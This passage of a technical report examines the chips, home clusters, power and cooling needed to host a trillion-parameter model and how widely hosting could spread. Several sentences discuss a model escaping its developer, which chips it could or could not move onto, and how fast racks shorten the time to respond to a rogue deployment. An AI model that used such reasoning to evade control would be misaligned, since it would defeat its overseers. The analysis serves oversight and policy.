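The first product of the deal is the Groq 3 chip, which Samsung manufactures. According to NVIDIA, each chip has 500 MB of memory, and a rack of 256 chips, called the LPX, has 128 GB. Kimi K3's weights would fill 3,120 chips, which would require 13 racks. The same weights would fit in less than a tenth of the memory of one Vera Rubin rack.

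To run large models, NVIDIA pairs LPX racks with Vera Rubin racks and divides each layer between the two. The Vera Rubin GPUs compute attention, since they have enough memory for the KV caches, and send the result to the Groq chips in the LPX racks. The Groq chips run the experts and send their output back for the next layer. The GPUs also do all the prefill, so they need a complete set of weights, including those for the experts.

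At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's experts take up 1,446.5 GB and would need 12 LPX racks. NVIDIA gives the chips' speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and if the chips also had to store the weights at 8 bits, the experts would need 22 racks.

This arrangement works only if the two kinds of chip are close together. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per second has one millisecond for each token. With Kimi K3, data would cross between the GPUs and the Groq chips 184 times per token, which leaves about 5 microseconds per crossing, including the computation. Light travels about 1 km through glass fiber in that time. Speculative decoding would allow a few times as long for each crossing, but the racks would still have to be on the same site.

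NVIDIA projects that an LPX and Vera Rubin system will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. The projection assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters that writes 400 tokens per second for each user, a speed at which GPUs alone are very inefficient. The measured results so far are for a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. StorageReview reports a speed of 3,401 tokens per second, about four times that of the nearest competitor. The LPX is in full production, and specialized cloud companies are among its first customers.

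### Separate chips for reading and writing

Operators that run prefill and decode on separate servers can also use a different kind of chip for each. Using a wafer full of fast SRAM to process a long prompt is wasteful, because prefill depends less on memory speed than decode does.

Cerebras now uses AMD GPUs for prefill on part of its cloud, while CS-3 systems generate the output. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that this setup produces five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3 systems alone, at the same speed for each user. The measurement comes from a service in regular use, but the model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The gain could differ for a model the size of Kimi K3.

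In September 2025, NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip designed specifically for prefill. It has 128 GB of graphics memory, which is slower and cheaper than HBM. According to 3DTested, the Groq 3 displaced one of NVIDIA's own chips from its product plans, and this was probably the CPX.

Splitting the stages increases the minimum amount of hardware, because both stages run the whole model and each group of chips needs its own complete set of weights. For Kimi K3, an operator would need a GPU server in addition to the 59 wafers. Xie and colleagues point out that the operator also has to choose the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when buying it, but the ratio users need changes over time. An operator with only GPUs can move them between stages.

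The two groups don't have to be as close together as the GPUs and Groq chips, because they transfer the KV cache once per prompt instead of exchanging data twice per layer. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, Kimi K3's cache and KDA states take 3.2 GB at the usual precision. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send this in about a quarter of a second, even to another city. Cerebras's standard design still puts both groups on one network in the same place. The design is available to partners for their own data centers, and Amazon Web Services and three smaller companies have early access.

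### Cloud companies' own chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. These accelerators use HBM, so running a model takes about as many of them as it would GPUs. Google's TPU 8i, its latest chip for inference, has 288 GB of HBM, the same as a B300. It also has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as the previous generation, according to StorageReview.

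Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company chose the amount of SRAM in a TPU 8i to suit the KV caches of reasoning models. Kimi K3's cache for one agent with a million tokens, at two bytes per number, would fill the SRAM of 72 chips. A large model's weights go in HBM instead. The 1,152 chips in a pod have 442 GB of SRAM in total, less than a third of what Kimi K3's weights need, but enough HBM for about 200 copies of the model.

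Amazon's Trainium3, from December 2025, has 144 GB of HBM and comes in systems of up to 144 chips. Eleven chips could hold Kimi K3's weights. Microsoft's Maia 200, from January 2026, has 216 GB and draws 750 watts, and eight could hold the same weights. Amazon, Microsoft and Google use their own chips to run some of the leading closed models, including Google's Gemini, but the models' sizes are not public.

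Customers mostly rent these chips instead of buying them. Google Cloud, for example, offers Ironwood, the generation before the TPU 8i, to any cloud customer (*Tensor Processing Units*). The cloud company can cut off a renter's access.

### Models fixed in silicon

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, goes further than Cerebras and Groq by building a model's weights permanently into the chip's circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The chip generates 16,960 tokens per second and draws about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that Taalas promises a tenth of the power consumption and a twentieth of the cost of running a model on GPUs.

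Taalas had to compress the model heavily to fit it on one chip. It stored some weights in 3 bits and others in 6, which it acknowledges made the model somewhat worse. Its second-generation chip, the HC2, uses standard 4-bit formats.

Each new model requires a new chip, but operators can make small changes to an existing model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Taalas limits the cost by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers of material for each model. The company says a new version takes about two months to make, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

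The HC2 is for models of about 20 billion parameters, so Kimi K3 would need about 140 chips. Each would hold a different part of the model, so Taalas would have to make about 140 versions of the chip. If each chip drew 200 watts, like the HC1, the set would draw 28 kilowatts, about twice as much as a B300 server. The agents' KV caches would need additional memory, because a cache changes with every token and can't be stored in the chips' fixed circuits.

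Nobody has publicly shown a hardwired model near this size. Wccftech reports that Taalas ran DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips at 12,000 tokens per second for each user. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or about 22 billion per chip. That is close to the HC2's planned capacity but almost three times the HC1's, so the reported result is probably a projection for the HC2.

AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. Before the purchase, Taalas offered its HC1 chip through its own online service.

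Leading models may change too quickly for hardwired chips. When Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced Kimi K3 after about four months, operators with GPUs only had to download a new file, but an operator with 140 hardwired chips would have had to replace them all.

### Which chips concentrate hosting

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips per system | Chips to hold Kimi K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300, for comparison | 288 GB | 8 | 6 |
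| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 3 | 36 |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 256 | 3,120 |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 1,152 | 6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 144 | 11 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 4 | 8 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion parameters, fixed | 1 | about 350, all custom-made |
| Taalas HC2, planned | about 20 billion parameters, fixed | not announced | about 140, all custom-made |

Cerebras and Groq chips most limit who can host a model. Running Kimi K3 on them takes more than a dozen racks and probably tens of millions of dollars, so only a company with a substantial data center could do it. The cloud companies' chips leave fewer companies in control of the hardware, even though a model needs no more of these chips than it would GPUs.

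Hardwired chips could make hosting less concentrated, especially for small models. An HC1 draws about as much power as a desktop computer, and its owner doesn't need a weight file or a server full of GPUs. Nobody could delete the model from such a chip remotely, and a developer who found a dangerous flaw could fix it only as far as an adapter allows. But a model that escaped from its developer could not move onto chips made for another model. It would need a chip factory to make chips for it, which would be hard to arrange in secret.

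Cerebras and Groq systems do not make Kimi K3 harder to host elsewhere as long as eight-GPU servers are on sale. But they could leave people less time to respond to a rogue deployment inside a data center that has them. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens per second produces as much text in one hour as an agent writing 76 tokens per second on a B300 server produces in about 13 hours.

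## Running the same model outside a data center

Researchers and hobbyists have run trillion-parameter models, with every expert included, on a single server with ordinary memory, on four Apple desktop computers and, in Kimi K3's case, on 16 small NVIDIA machines in someone's home. Most of these setups generate 10 to 30 tokens per second for one user, which is faster than most people read.

They can do this because a mixture-of-experts model reads only a small part of its weights for each token, although it has to store all of them. As in Erdil's formula, memory speed limits how fast a single user can get tokens:

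tokens per second = memory speed / bytes read per token

Outside the data-center market, enough memory to hold the model is fairly easy to buy, but memory as fast as HBM is harder to buy, so the model runs slowly.

### Experts in ordinary server memory

KTransformers, the program compared with FluxMoE in an earlier section, divides a model between a server's GPU and its main processor, the CPU. *KTransformers*, the paper that introduced it, argues that mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement when few requests run at once. The GPU holds attention and the shared experts, while the routed experts stay in the server's ordinary memory. At each layer, the GPU computes attention and sends the token's list of numbers to the CPU, which reads the chosen experts from memory, does their arithmetic and returns the result.

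Copying the chosen experts to the GPU instead is much slower. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2027), in *RAPIDMoE*, put the time to copy eight experts for one layer of DeepSeek-V3 at 12.3 milliseconds, while running at ten tokens per second allows only 1.64 milliseconds per layer. *CCAMoE* (2026) explains that copying slows the model most when there are few requests, because the GPU then has little other work while it waits.

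*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test with a trillion-parameter model. The server had two AMD processors, 1.15 TB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s, which are graphics cards for gaming PCs. It ran Kimi K2 at the original 8-bit precision and generated 22.4 tokens per second for one user. On two knowledge tests, the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of its published results.

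DeepSeek-R1 ran at nearly the same speed on this server, 21.5 tokens per second. The routed experts for one token take up about 20 GB at 8 bits. The memory delivers at most 1,228 GB per second, so reading them takes at least 17 milliseconds. In practice, the CPU spent about 28 milliseconds per token on the experts, and the rest of the model took another 19.

KTransformers also ran faster on machines with faster memory. With DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models at 4 bits, it generated 8 tokens per second on a server whose memory delivers 220 GB per second, about 16 on one with roughly twice that speed, and 22 on the server with 1,228 GB per second. The last gain was smaller because the software could not use all of the extra speed. The program by Wang, Hou and colleagues reached 28 tokens per second on the server with 1,228 GB per second.

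Serving more than two requests at once adds little to the server's total output, because each additional request requires reading more experts from memory. For DeepSeek-R1, total output rose from 21.5 tokens per second with one request to 33.6 with two, but was only about 35 with six.

The price of such a server depends heavily on the price of memory. Wang, Hou and colleagues assume $3 per GB for ordinary memory and $30 for HBM. The $3 figure looks out of date. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's *BIG AI Cluster Little Power the 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster* (2026) put the market price of 512 GB of desktop memory at nearly $15,000, or $29 per GB. Buying 1.15 TB would cost about $3,500 at $3 per GB, or about $34,000 at the reader's price.

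Kimi K3 would need a somewhat larger server. Its experts take up 1.45 TB, which 24 modules of 64 GB could hold, but the 114 GB of weights that every token uses would not fit on two RTX 5090s. The CPU would read about 26 GB of experts per token, not much more than for DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a user who fitted the model into 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090s by rounding its weights to about 2 bits. The standard benchmark program crashed, so the speed in the title is only the user's own reading.

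RapidMoE makes better use of the GPUs by splitting each expert's weights into two parts. It stores a very rough version of every expert, at about 1.75 bits per weight, on the GPUs and a 2.5-bit correction in ordinary memory. For each token, the few experts with the highest router scores run with the correction, and the others run without it. On a server with 512 GB of older memory and two A800s, which are data-center chips with 80 GB each, DeepSeek-R1 generated 21.8 tokens per second for one user and 43.6 in total for four. With KTransformers, the same machine generated 8.0 and 10.5. Accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary 4-bit version. For Kimi K3, the rough versions alone would take nearly 600 GB of GPU memory, about as much as eight A800s have.

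A computer can run a model that does not fit in its memory by reading experts from its SSD as it needs them. Willison (2026) cites a user who reported running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 this way on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. Kimi K3 would be very slow, because an SSD that reads 5 GB per second would need about five seconds to fetch the experts for one token.

### Clusters of desktop machines

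NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer with a GB10 chip and 128 GB of memory shared by its CPU and GPU. Sixteen of them have 2 TB, enough to hold all of Kimi K3 in its original 4-bit format. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, a user describes building such a cluster at home by combining their eight machines with their brother's eight.

The user initially measured over 21 tokens per second on this cluster, then found that the model had been repeating itself, which inflated the speed by making its output easy for the draft model to guess. In real use the model wrote about 15 tokens per second, and 8 or 9 with 64,000 tokens of context. At that point the user considered the cluster too slow for coding agents. Later software reached 21 tokens per second on ordinary text with a short context, 13 at 60,000 tokens and 11 at 120,000, and the user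 began to find the cluster usable. The user has published the software, so others with 16 machines can check these figures.

The memory formula gives a limit to compare them with:

1. For one token, Kimi K3 reads about 140 GB of weights.
2. Each DGX Spark reads 273 GB per second, according to Willison. The cluster uses tensor parallelism, so all 16 machines read their shares at the same time, at a combined 4,368 GB per second.
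3. Reading the weights therefore takes 32 milliseconds, which allows at most 31 tokens per second. Eight GB300s need only 2.2 milliseconds.

The cluster also uses speculative decoding, which should raise the limit, but each pass takes longer. A pass that checks eight tokens uses about 13% of the experts, instead of 2% for a single token, so it reads roughly 308 GB and takes 70 milliseconds. If each pass yielded 2.6 to 4.7 tokens, as in vLLM's tests on data-center chips, the limit would be 37 to 67 tokens per second.

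The measured 21 is well below that, probably partly because the machines have to combine their partial results over Ethernet cables 186 times per pass. ServeTheHome, which built a cluster of eight, warns that eight machines do not give eight times the speed of one and recommends using as few as the model will fit on. Faster cables may not help much. *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report*, another forum post, found that doubling the network's bandwidth barely changed the speed for a single user with a 550-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the delay on each exchange matters more.

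The cluster's speed falls by almost half when the context reaches 120,000 tokens. At that length, each machine has to read about 3.3 GB of cache per pass, but this takes only 12 milliseconds, which is too little to explain the slowdown. Better software could probably recover some of the lost speed.

A cluster can also be built from fewer, larger machines, such as Apple's Mac Studio. The M3 Ultra version came with up to 512 GB of shared memory, which it reads at 819 GB per second. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) connected four Mac Studios lent by Apple and ran Kimi K2 Thinking at around 30 tokens per second. The software was new and sometimes failed, which meant restarting the whole cluster.

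That speed depends on a feature called RDMA, which lets one Mac read another's memory directly and cuts the delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports 5 tokens per second for Kimi K2 without RDMA and 25 with it.

Four Mac Studios with the largest memory option, 512 GB, have a combined 2 TB. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* recounts a test in which such a cluster ran Kimi K3 at 14.7 tokens per second, but with the weights reduced to 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Apple has since stopped selling the 512 GB model.

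### Machines joined over the internet

Petals, a 2022 system, runs a model as a pipeline on volunteers' graphics cards in different places. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent, so if a machine disconnects, another can rebuild the missing part of the cache and take over.

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) tested its system with BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters. Fourteen graphics cards in homes and university labs across Europe and North America generated 0.83 tokens per second. In a separate test with 12 simulated machines, each token took almost a second longer when the round trip between machines rose from under 5 milliseconds to 100. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made no difference.

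According to *SwarmHarness* (2026), Petals had more than 800 contributing machines at its peak, but their owners got nothing in return. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that keeps each chain of machines within one region and makes it as short as possible. Its throughput was on average 1.58 times that of earlier decentralized systems, but the largest models tested had only tens of billions of parameters. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides a model between one local device and one cloud server to keep the user's text private.

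These tests used models with far fewer than a trillion parameters, but the memory formula gives a rough estimate for Kimi K3. Suppose 16 DGX Sparks in 16 different homes each held a sixteenth of the layers. They would read their weights one after another, which takes 140 / 273 = 0.51 seconds per token. Sixteen trips of 20 milliseconds, the coast-to-coast delay used earlier, would add 0.32 seconds. One user would get about 1.2 tokens per second.

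Distance would reduce total output much less than it would slow each agent. Each machine would be busy for only 32 milliseconds per token and could work on other requests in between. With about 26 requests in progress, the chain could in theory finish a token every 32 milliseconds, or 31 per second, the same as the single-user limit for 16 machines in one room. A group of agents working in parallel can therefore still use most of the hardware.

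### How many setups equal a rack

The table gives the speed for one user with a short context.

| Setup | Model and precision | Memory | Cost | Power | Tokens per second | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with two RTX 5090s | Kimi K2, 8 bits | 1.15 TB, plus 64 GB on the cards | $3,500 to $34,000 for the memory alone | About 1.7 kW | 22.4 | Conference paper by Wang, Hou and colleagues |
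| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking, mostly 4 bits | 1.5 TB | Just under $40,000 | Under 1 kW | About 30 | Published test by Geerling |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K3, 2.3 bits | 2 TB | About $64,000 | Under 1 kW | 14.7 | Test retold by MindStudio |
| 16 DGX Sparks | Kimi K3, original 4-bit format | 2 TB | About $100,000 | Just over 2 kW | 21 | Forum user's measurements, with published software |
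| 14 graphics cards on the internet | BLOOM, 8 bits | 244 GB | Volunteers' own machines | About 3 kW | 0.83 | Paper by Borzunov and colleagues |

The power figures for the server and the internet setup are sums of the makers' ratings for the main chips. The cost of the DGX Sparks, which includes networking, is an estimate from a user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3. Another user there put the price of 22 new H100s, about the fewest that can hold the model, at $550,000 to $660,000. The Sparks' power figure also comes from a forum user, who suggested running eight machines on each of two ordinary household circuits. A B300 server draws about seven times as much.

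Data-center hardware produces far more total output. In NVIDIA's coding test, 16 GB300s running Kimi K3 produced about 995 output tokens per second. Coding sessions have long contexts, so the fairest comparison is with the DGX Spark cluster's speed at a context of 120,000 tokens, which is 11 tokens per second. It would take 88 of these clusters to match the 16 GB300s, and about 400 to match a full rack with the same output per chip. Those 400 would cost around $40 million and draw 0.8 megawatts.

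This assumes that each cluster serves one request at a time. By the memory formula, serving 16 short requests at once could raise a cluster's output almost fivefold, which would reduce the number of clusters needed to about 85. Nobody in the forum thread had measured this gain.

The gap is larger for short chats with a trillion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis's *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* reports 5,601 tokens per second per chip on a GB300 rack, with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. If that figure counts both input and output tokens, as SemiAnalysis's Kimi K3 figures do, the rack generates about 45,000 output tokens per second. Matching that would take around 2,000 servers like the one with two RTX 5090s if each served a single user, or about 1,300 if each handled several requests at once.

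### What the slow setups are good for

A speed of 15 to 20 tokens per second is enough for a chat if the prompt is short, but long prompts take a while to process. The DGX Sparks took almost three minutes to process 120,000 tokens before they began generating a response. The server with two RTX 5090s can process about 45,000 tokens in 30 seconds because it copies whole layers of experts to the graphics cards and uses them for the entire prompt.

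Coding agents are slow but workable. A session with 65 turns of 444 tokens, the medians that Chen and colleagues recorded, comes to about 29,000 output tokens. Generating them would take 43 minutes on the DGX Sparks at 11 tokens per second, compared with about 8 minutes on NVIDIA's 16 GB300s. In the test on four Mac Studios, Kimi K3 took four hours to build a web application that a cloud service finished in 15 minutes, although the cloud service used different models.

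The setups are better suited to work that can run overnight, such as checking a large program for errors or summarizing documents. One forum user argued that speed hardly matters for Kimi K3 because it can work for many hours without supervision. At 11 tokens per second, the cluster would generate nearly a million tokens a day, or about 700,000 words. The cluster is a poor fit for tasks that need quick responses or hundreds of agents working at once.

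## Power and cooling for the racks

A GB300 NVL72 rack draws about 135 kilowatts, as much as nine eight-chip servers, and takes up less than a square meter of floor. Few buildings can deliver that much power to one spot or remove the heat. Kimi K3 can also run on a server with eight B300s, the smallest standard machine that holds it, which needs no special wiring inside the rack and no water cooling. If the model required NVL72 racks, wiring and plumbing would greatly limit where anyone could host it.

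### How much power a rack draws

The racks are dense because NVLink runs over copper cables, which can carry its fast signals only a short distance. Huntington and Tu explain in NVIDIA's white paper *800 VDC Architecture* that the chips therefore have to be close together, which concentrates the power they use. Packing them together does not raise the power used per chip, which, including each chip's share of the processors, switches and fans, is about the same in a GB300 rack as in a B300 server.

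| System | Chips | Power | Power per chip | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 server | 8 | 14.5 kW | 1.8 kW | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | about 120 kW | 1.7 kW | Mostly liquid |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW | 1.9 kW | Mostly liquid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | up to 227 kW | 3.2 kW | All liquid |

The GB200 figure comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide, while the server maker Supermicro (2025) gives 125 to 135 kW for the same rack. The GB300 figure comes from Lenovo, which also sells these systems. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA gives 227 kW at the chips' highest power setting, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* page gives up to 240 kW. Some NVIDIA documents include a figure of 330 kW, but Huntington and Tu describe this as the most the rack's power equipment can deliver.

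NVIDIA's next generation of power equipment will support up to 570 kW per rack. After that, the company plans racks of a megawatt or more, starting with a design called Kyber in 2027.

Ordinary data centers are far below these levels. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 data center owners and operators for *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, a report from a company that certifies and studies data centers. Typical rack power averaged just over 11 kW across sites, or 7.8 kW without a few very dense ones, and the most common answer was 4 to 5 kW. Only 24% of sites had any rack of 30 kW or more.

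Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports that a survey by the trade association AFCOM found a much higher average of 27 kW in 2026, up from 16 kW the year before. That is still only a fifth of the power of a GB300 rack. Both surveys are a better guide to how many buildings have dense racks than to how much computing happens in them, because one huge AI site can hold more chips than hundreds of small ones.

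### Why air stops being enough

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer turns into heat. Current heats the wires and transistors it passes through. The computer doesn't lift anything, stores almost no energy, and sends out very little energy through its network cables. NVIDIA lists the B300 server's maximum heat output as 49,476 BTU per hour, which equals its power draw of 14.5 kW.

The server's fans move about 0.7 cubic meters of air per second through it, at about 12 km/h. Warming a cubic meter of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so the server's 14.5 kilowatts of heat warm the air by about 14.5 / (0.7 × 1.2) = 17 °C. The server is 44 cm high, which leaves room for tall metal fins on the chips.

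A GB300 rack puts four GPUs in a tray only 4.4 cm high, so they are five times as densely packed. If each of the 18 trays produced 6 kW of heat, air would have to blow through the tray at about 55 km/h to leave only 17 °C warmer. The pressure needed rises with roughly the square of the air speed, so the fans would use about 20 times as much power per kilowatt of heat removed.

Water holds far more heat than air. Warming a liter by 1 °C takes 4.18 kilojoules, about 3,500 times as much as for a liter of air. For a rack that produces 130 kW, with water that leaves 10 °C warmer than it arrived, the necessary flow is

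130 / (4.18 × 10) = 3.1 liters per second

Cooling water flows through the rack at about the rate of 20 showers running at once, although it circulates in a closed loop. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 10 °C would take almost 11,000 liters of air per second.

Manufacturers' figures are close to this estimate. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* calls for at least 1.5 liters per minute for each kilowatt, or 3.25 liters per second for 130 kW. Lenovo specifies 2.95 liters per second for its GB300 rack if the coolant arrives at 45 °C, but only about 1 liter per second if it arrives at 25 °C, because cooler liquid can absorb more heat before it gets too warm. The formula above gives an exit temperature of about 54 °C in both cases.

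### From the cold plate to the outdoor air

In NVIDIA's reference design, the heat passes through two separate loops on its way out of the building:

1. Coolant flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the chips. Pipes at the back of the rack bring it in and take it away again.
2. The warm coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. Its heat passes into the building's own water there, but the two liquids never mix, so dirt from the building's pipes cannot clog the cold plates.
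3. The building's water carries the heat to a plant room and then to dry coolers outside. Fans blow outdoor air over tubes with metal fins, as in a car's radiator, and the cooled water returns.

Dry coolers evaporate no water, but they can only cool water to slightly above the temperature of the outdoor air. NVIDIA therefore designed the Vera Rubin rack to accept coolant at 45 °C, which is warmer than the air in most places on most days. NVIDIA expects a site in a cool climate such as Ireland's to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year. A site in Arizona may need extra cooling for much of the year and chillers, which work like large refrigerators, on the hottest days.

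Some liquid-cooled racks still need air cooling. Lenovo's GB300 rack transfers 118 kW of heat to liquid and 18 kW to air, because network modules, drives and some other parts have no cold plates. That 18 kW is more than the total heat from a typical rack in the Uptime survey. A heat exchanger in the rack's rear door can transfer this heat to a second liquid loop before the air reaches the room, as ServeTheHome explains. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack cools everything with liquid and has no fans in its trays.

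### From the grid to the chip

Power reaches a large site at more than 100,000 volts and a chip at about one volt. Today's equipment lowers it in stages:

1. A substation reduces the voltage to 34,500 volts for distribution around the site.
2. Transformers near the computer halls reduce it to 480 volts. Up to this point it is alternating current (AC), the kind that the grid supplies.
3. Power shelves in the rack convert it to direct current (DC) at about 50 volts and feed it into a busbar, a thick copper bar that runs up the back of the rack.
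4. Small converters next to the chips lower it the rest of the way.

The busbar becomes a problem as racks draw more power, because it has to carry more current. Current is power divided by voltage, so a 135 kW rack needs 2,700 amps at 50 volts. A 1-megawatt rack would need about 18,500 amps at 54 volts, the voltage NVIDIA now uses, but only 1,250 amps at 800 volts. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same busbar would lose less than 1/200 as much heat at 800 volts as at 54.

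In a text that Motion and Mechatronics reprinted, NVIDIA estimates that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar. Its power shelves would take up to 64 rack units of height, and today's racks have only 48. At 200 kg per rack, a 1-gigawatt data center with a thousand such racks would need 200 tons of copper for busbars, so NVIDIA's statement in the same text that it could need half a million tons can't be right.

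NVIDIA therefore plans to bring 800-volt direct current into the rack. In Kyber, a converter beside the GPU will lower it to 12 volts in one step, according to NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*. The company expects the system to improve efficiency from the grid to the chip by up to 5%, partly because it needs fewer conversions. Google and Microsoft are helping to develop it, and NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* reports that more than 80 manufacturers are building equipment for it.

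Sites that use 800-volt direct current need different circuit breakers because direct current never drops to zero. Alternating current does so more than a hundred times a second, which helps a breaker put out the electric arc that forms when it opens. Huntington and Tu list methods for assessing arc hazards among the standards still being prepared.

### What an older building needs

Many existing buildings have enough total power for a few dense racks, but their wiring divides it among many racks that each use much less. One GB300 rack uses as much power as 17 racks drawing 7.8 kW each, which is Uptime's average excluding the densest sites. A building that supplies a megawatt to its computers could run seven GB300 racks and no other computers. Most of the room would be empty, and the owner would have to run much heavier cables to the seven racks. In NVIDIA's standard layout, each rack gets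 four 100-amp supplies at 480 volts, three of which are enough to run it.

An owner can later install racks that take 800 volts without rebuilding the whole electrical system. NVIDIA's power rack, a separate cabinet, converts a building's ordinary alternating current to 800 volts DC for the compute racks beside it. The first version delivers about 660 kW and was due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. It needs its own floor space and 12 to 24 cables rated for 100 amps.

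The building also needs coolant distribution units, pipes and outdoor coolers. For sites without a cooling tower or water supply, Supermicro sells a liquid-to-air unit that can handle 180 or 240 kW. It is easier to install, but it releases the rack's heat into the room, so the building's air conditioning must be powerful enough to remove it. Weight can also be an obstacle. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar, or about 2.1 tons per square meter if it has the dimensions Lenovo gives for the similar GB300 rack.

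The cooling parts inside the rack are a small part of the expense. Morgan Stanley estimates that they cost $49,860 for a GB300 rack and $55,710 for its Vera Rubin successor, according to TechRadar. These figures exclude pipes, outdoor coolers and new wiring, whose cost varies widely between buildings.

Supermicro promises that its prefabricated cooling modules will cut the time to get a data center running from months to weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro's datacenter-scale liquid cooling solution sets the stage for Nvidia Blackwell*. The modules can't speed up a utility that has to provide a larger grid connection, however. At old sites, major upgrades can also be expensive, or impossible without interrupting the computers already in use, as Donnellan and colleagues note in discussing energy efficiency. More than a quarter of the people they surveyed work in data centers over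 15 years old.

Even so, conversions are common. Half of the operators in an Uptime Institute survey (2025) had built or upgraded space for high-density computers within the past year. Much of that space is probably for racks that draw far less power than a GB300 rack, since only a quarter of sites had a rack of 30 kW or more in 2026.

### The smallest case: one server

The DGX B300 draws at most 15 kW. NVIDIA's datasheet describes the chassis as air-cooled, and Supermicro (2026) also sells an air-cooled server with the same eight chips. Buyers who want to save space can choose a liquid-cooled version half as high.

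The DGX B300 takes 200 to 240 volts through twelve power supplies, any six of which are enough to run it. Each supply plugs into its own 16-amp outlet. At 240 volts, the server draws about 60 amps. Many American houses have a grid connection that could supply this much, but they would need new circuits.

Cooling takes more planning. The air entering the server has to be between 10 and 30 °C. In a closed room of 50 cubic meters, the server's 14.5 kW of heat would at first warm the air by a degree about every four seconds, so the server would soon overheat without ventilation or air conditioning. An air conditioner that can remove this heat is about the size of one for a large house. In a cool climate, strong fans and filtered outdoor air could cool the server for most of the year.

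Many existing data centers could take the server without major work. Bizo and Davis report that 39% of sites in the same 2026 Uptime survey already have at least one rack of 20 kW or more, which is enough for one B300 server and its network equipment. Another 36% have racks that reach 10 to 19 kW, and some of those could take one too. Only 13% have any rack of 50 kW or more, but an operator with several servers can spread them across racks. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four in a rack, about 56 kW in total, but allows fewer per rack where a building can't supply that much.

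Electricity is a small part of the cost. The average site in the Uptime survey uses 1.52 kW for every kilowatt that reaches the computers, so running one server takes about 22 kW in total. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $2,400 a month, compared with about $17,500 to rent the server at the price used earlier.

The table separates what Kimi K3 needs to run at all from what an operator needs to run it cheaply for many users.

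| Requirement | To run at all: one B300 server | To run cheaply at scale: one GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 14.5 kW | 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW |
| Supply | 200 to 240 volts, 16-amp outlets | Heavy three-phase cables, up to 480 volts |
| Cooling | 0.7 cubic meters of air per second, at 30 °C or below | 1 to 3 liters of coolant per second, plus air for 18 kW |
| Building work | New circuits and perhaps an air conditioner | Coolant loops, outdoor coolers and often a stronger floor |

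Neither the server nor the slower setups described earlier need an 800-volt supply, which matters only for the densest racks.

Air-cooled servers may become rarer. NVIDIA's next eight-chip server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, draws about 24 kW and requires liquid cooling, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a page from the server manufacturer 2CRSi. The new server is much faster than the B300 server but has the same 2.3 TB of high-bandwidth memory, so a model that fits on it will also fit on the air-cooled B300 servers already in use.

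## Who owns the hardware and how many sites could host a model

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But running one instance of Kimi K3 takes less than a millionth of the world's capacity, and probably several thousand sites have the hardware to do it.

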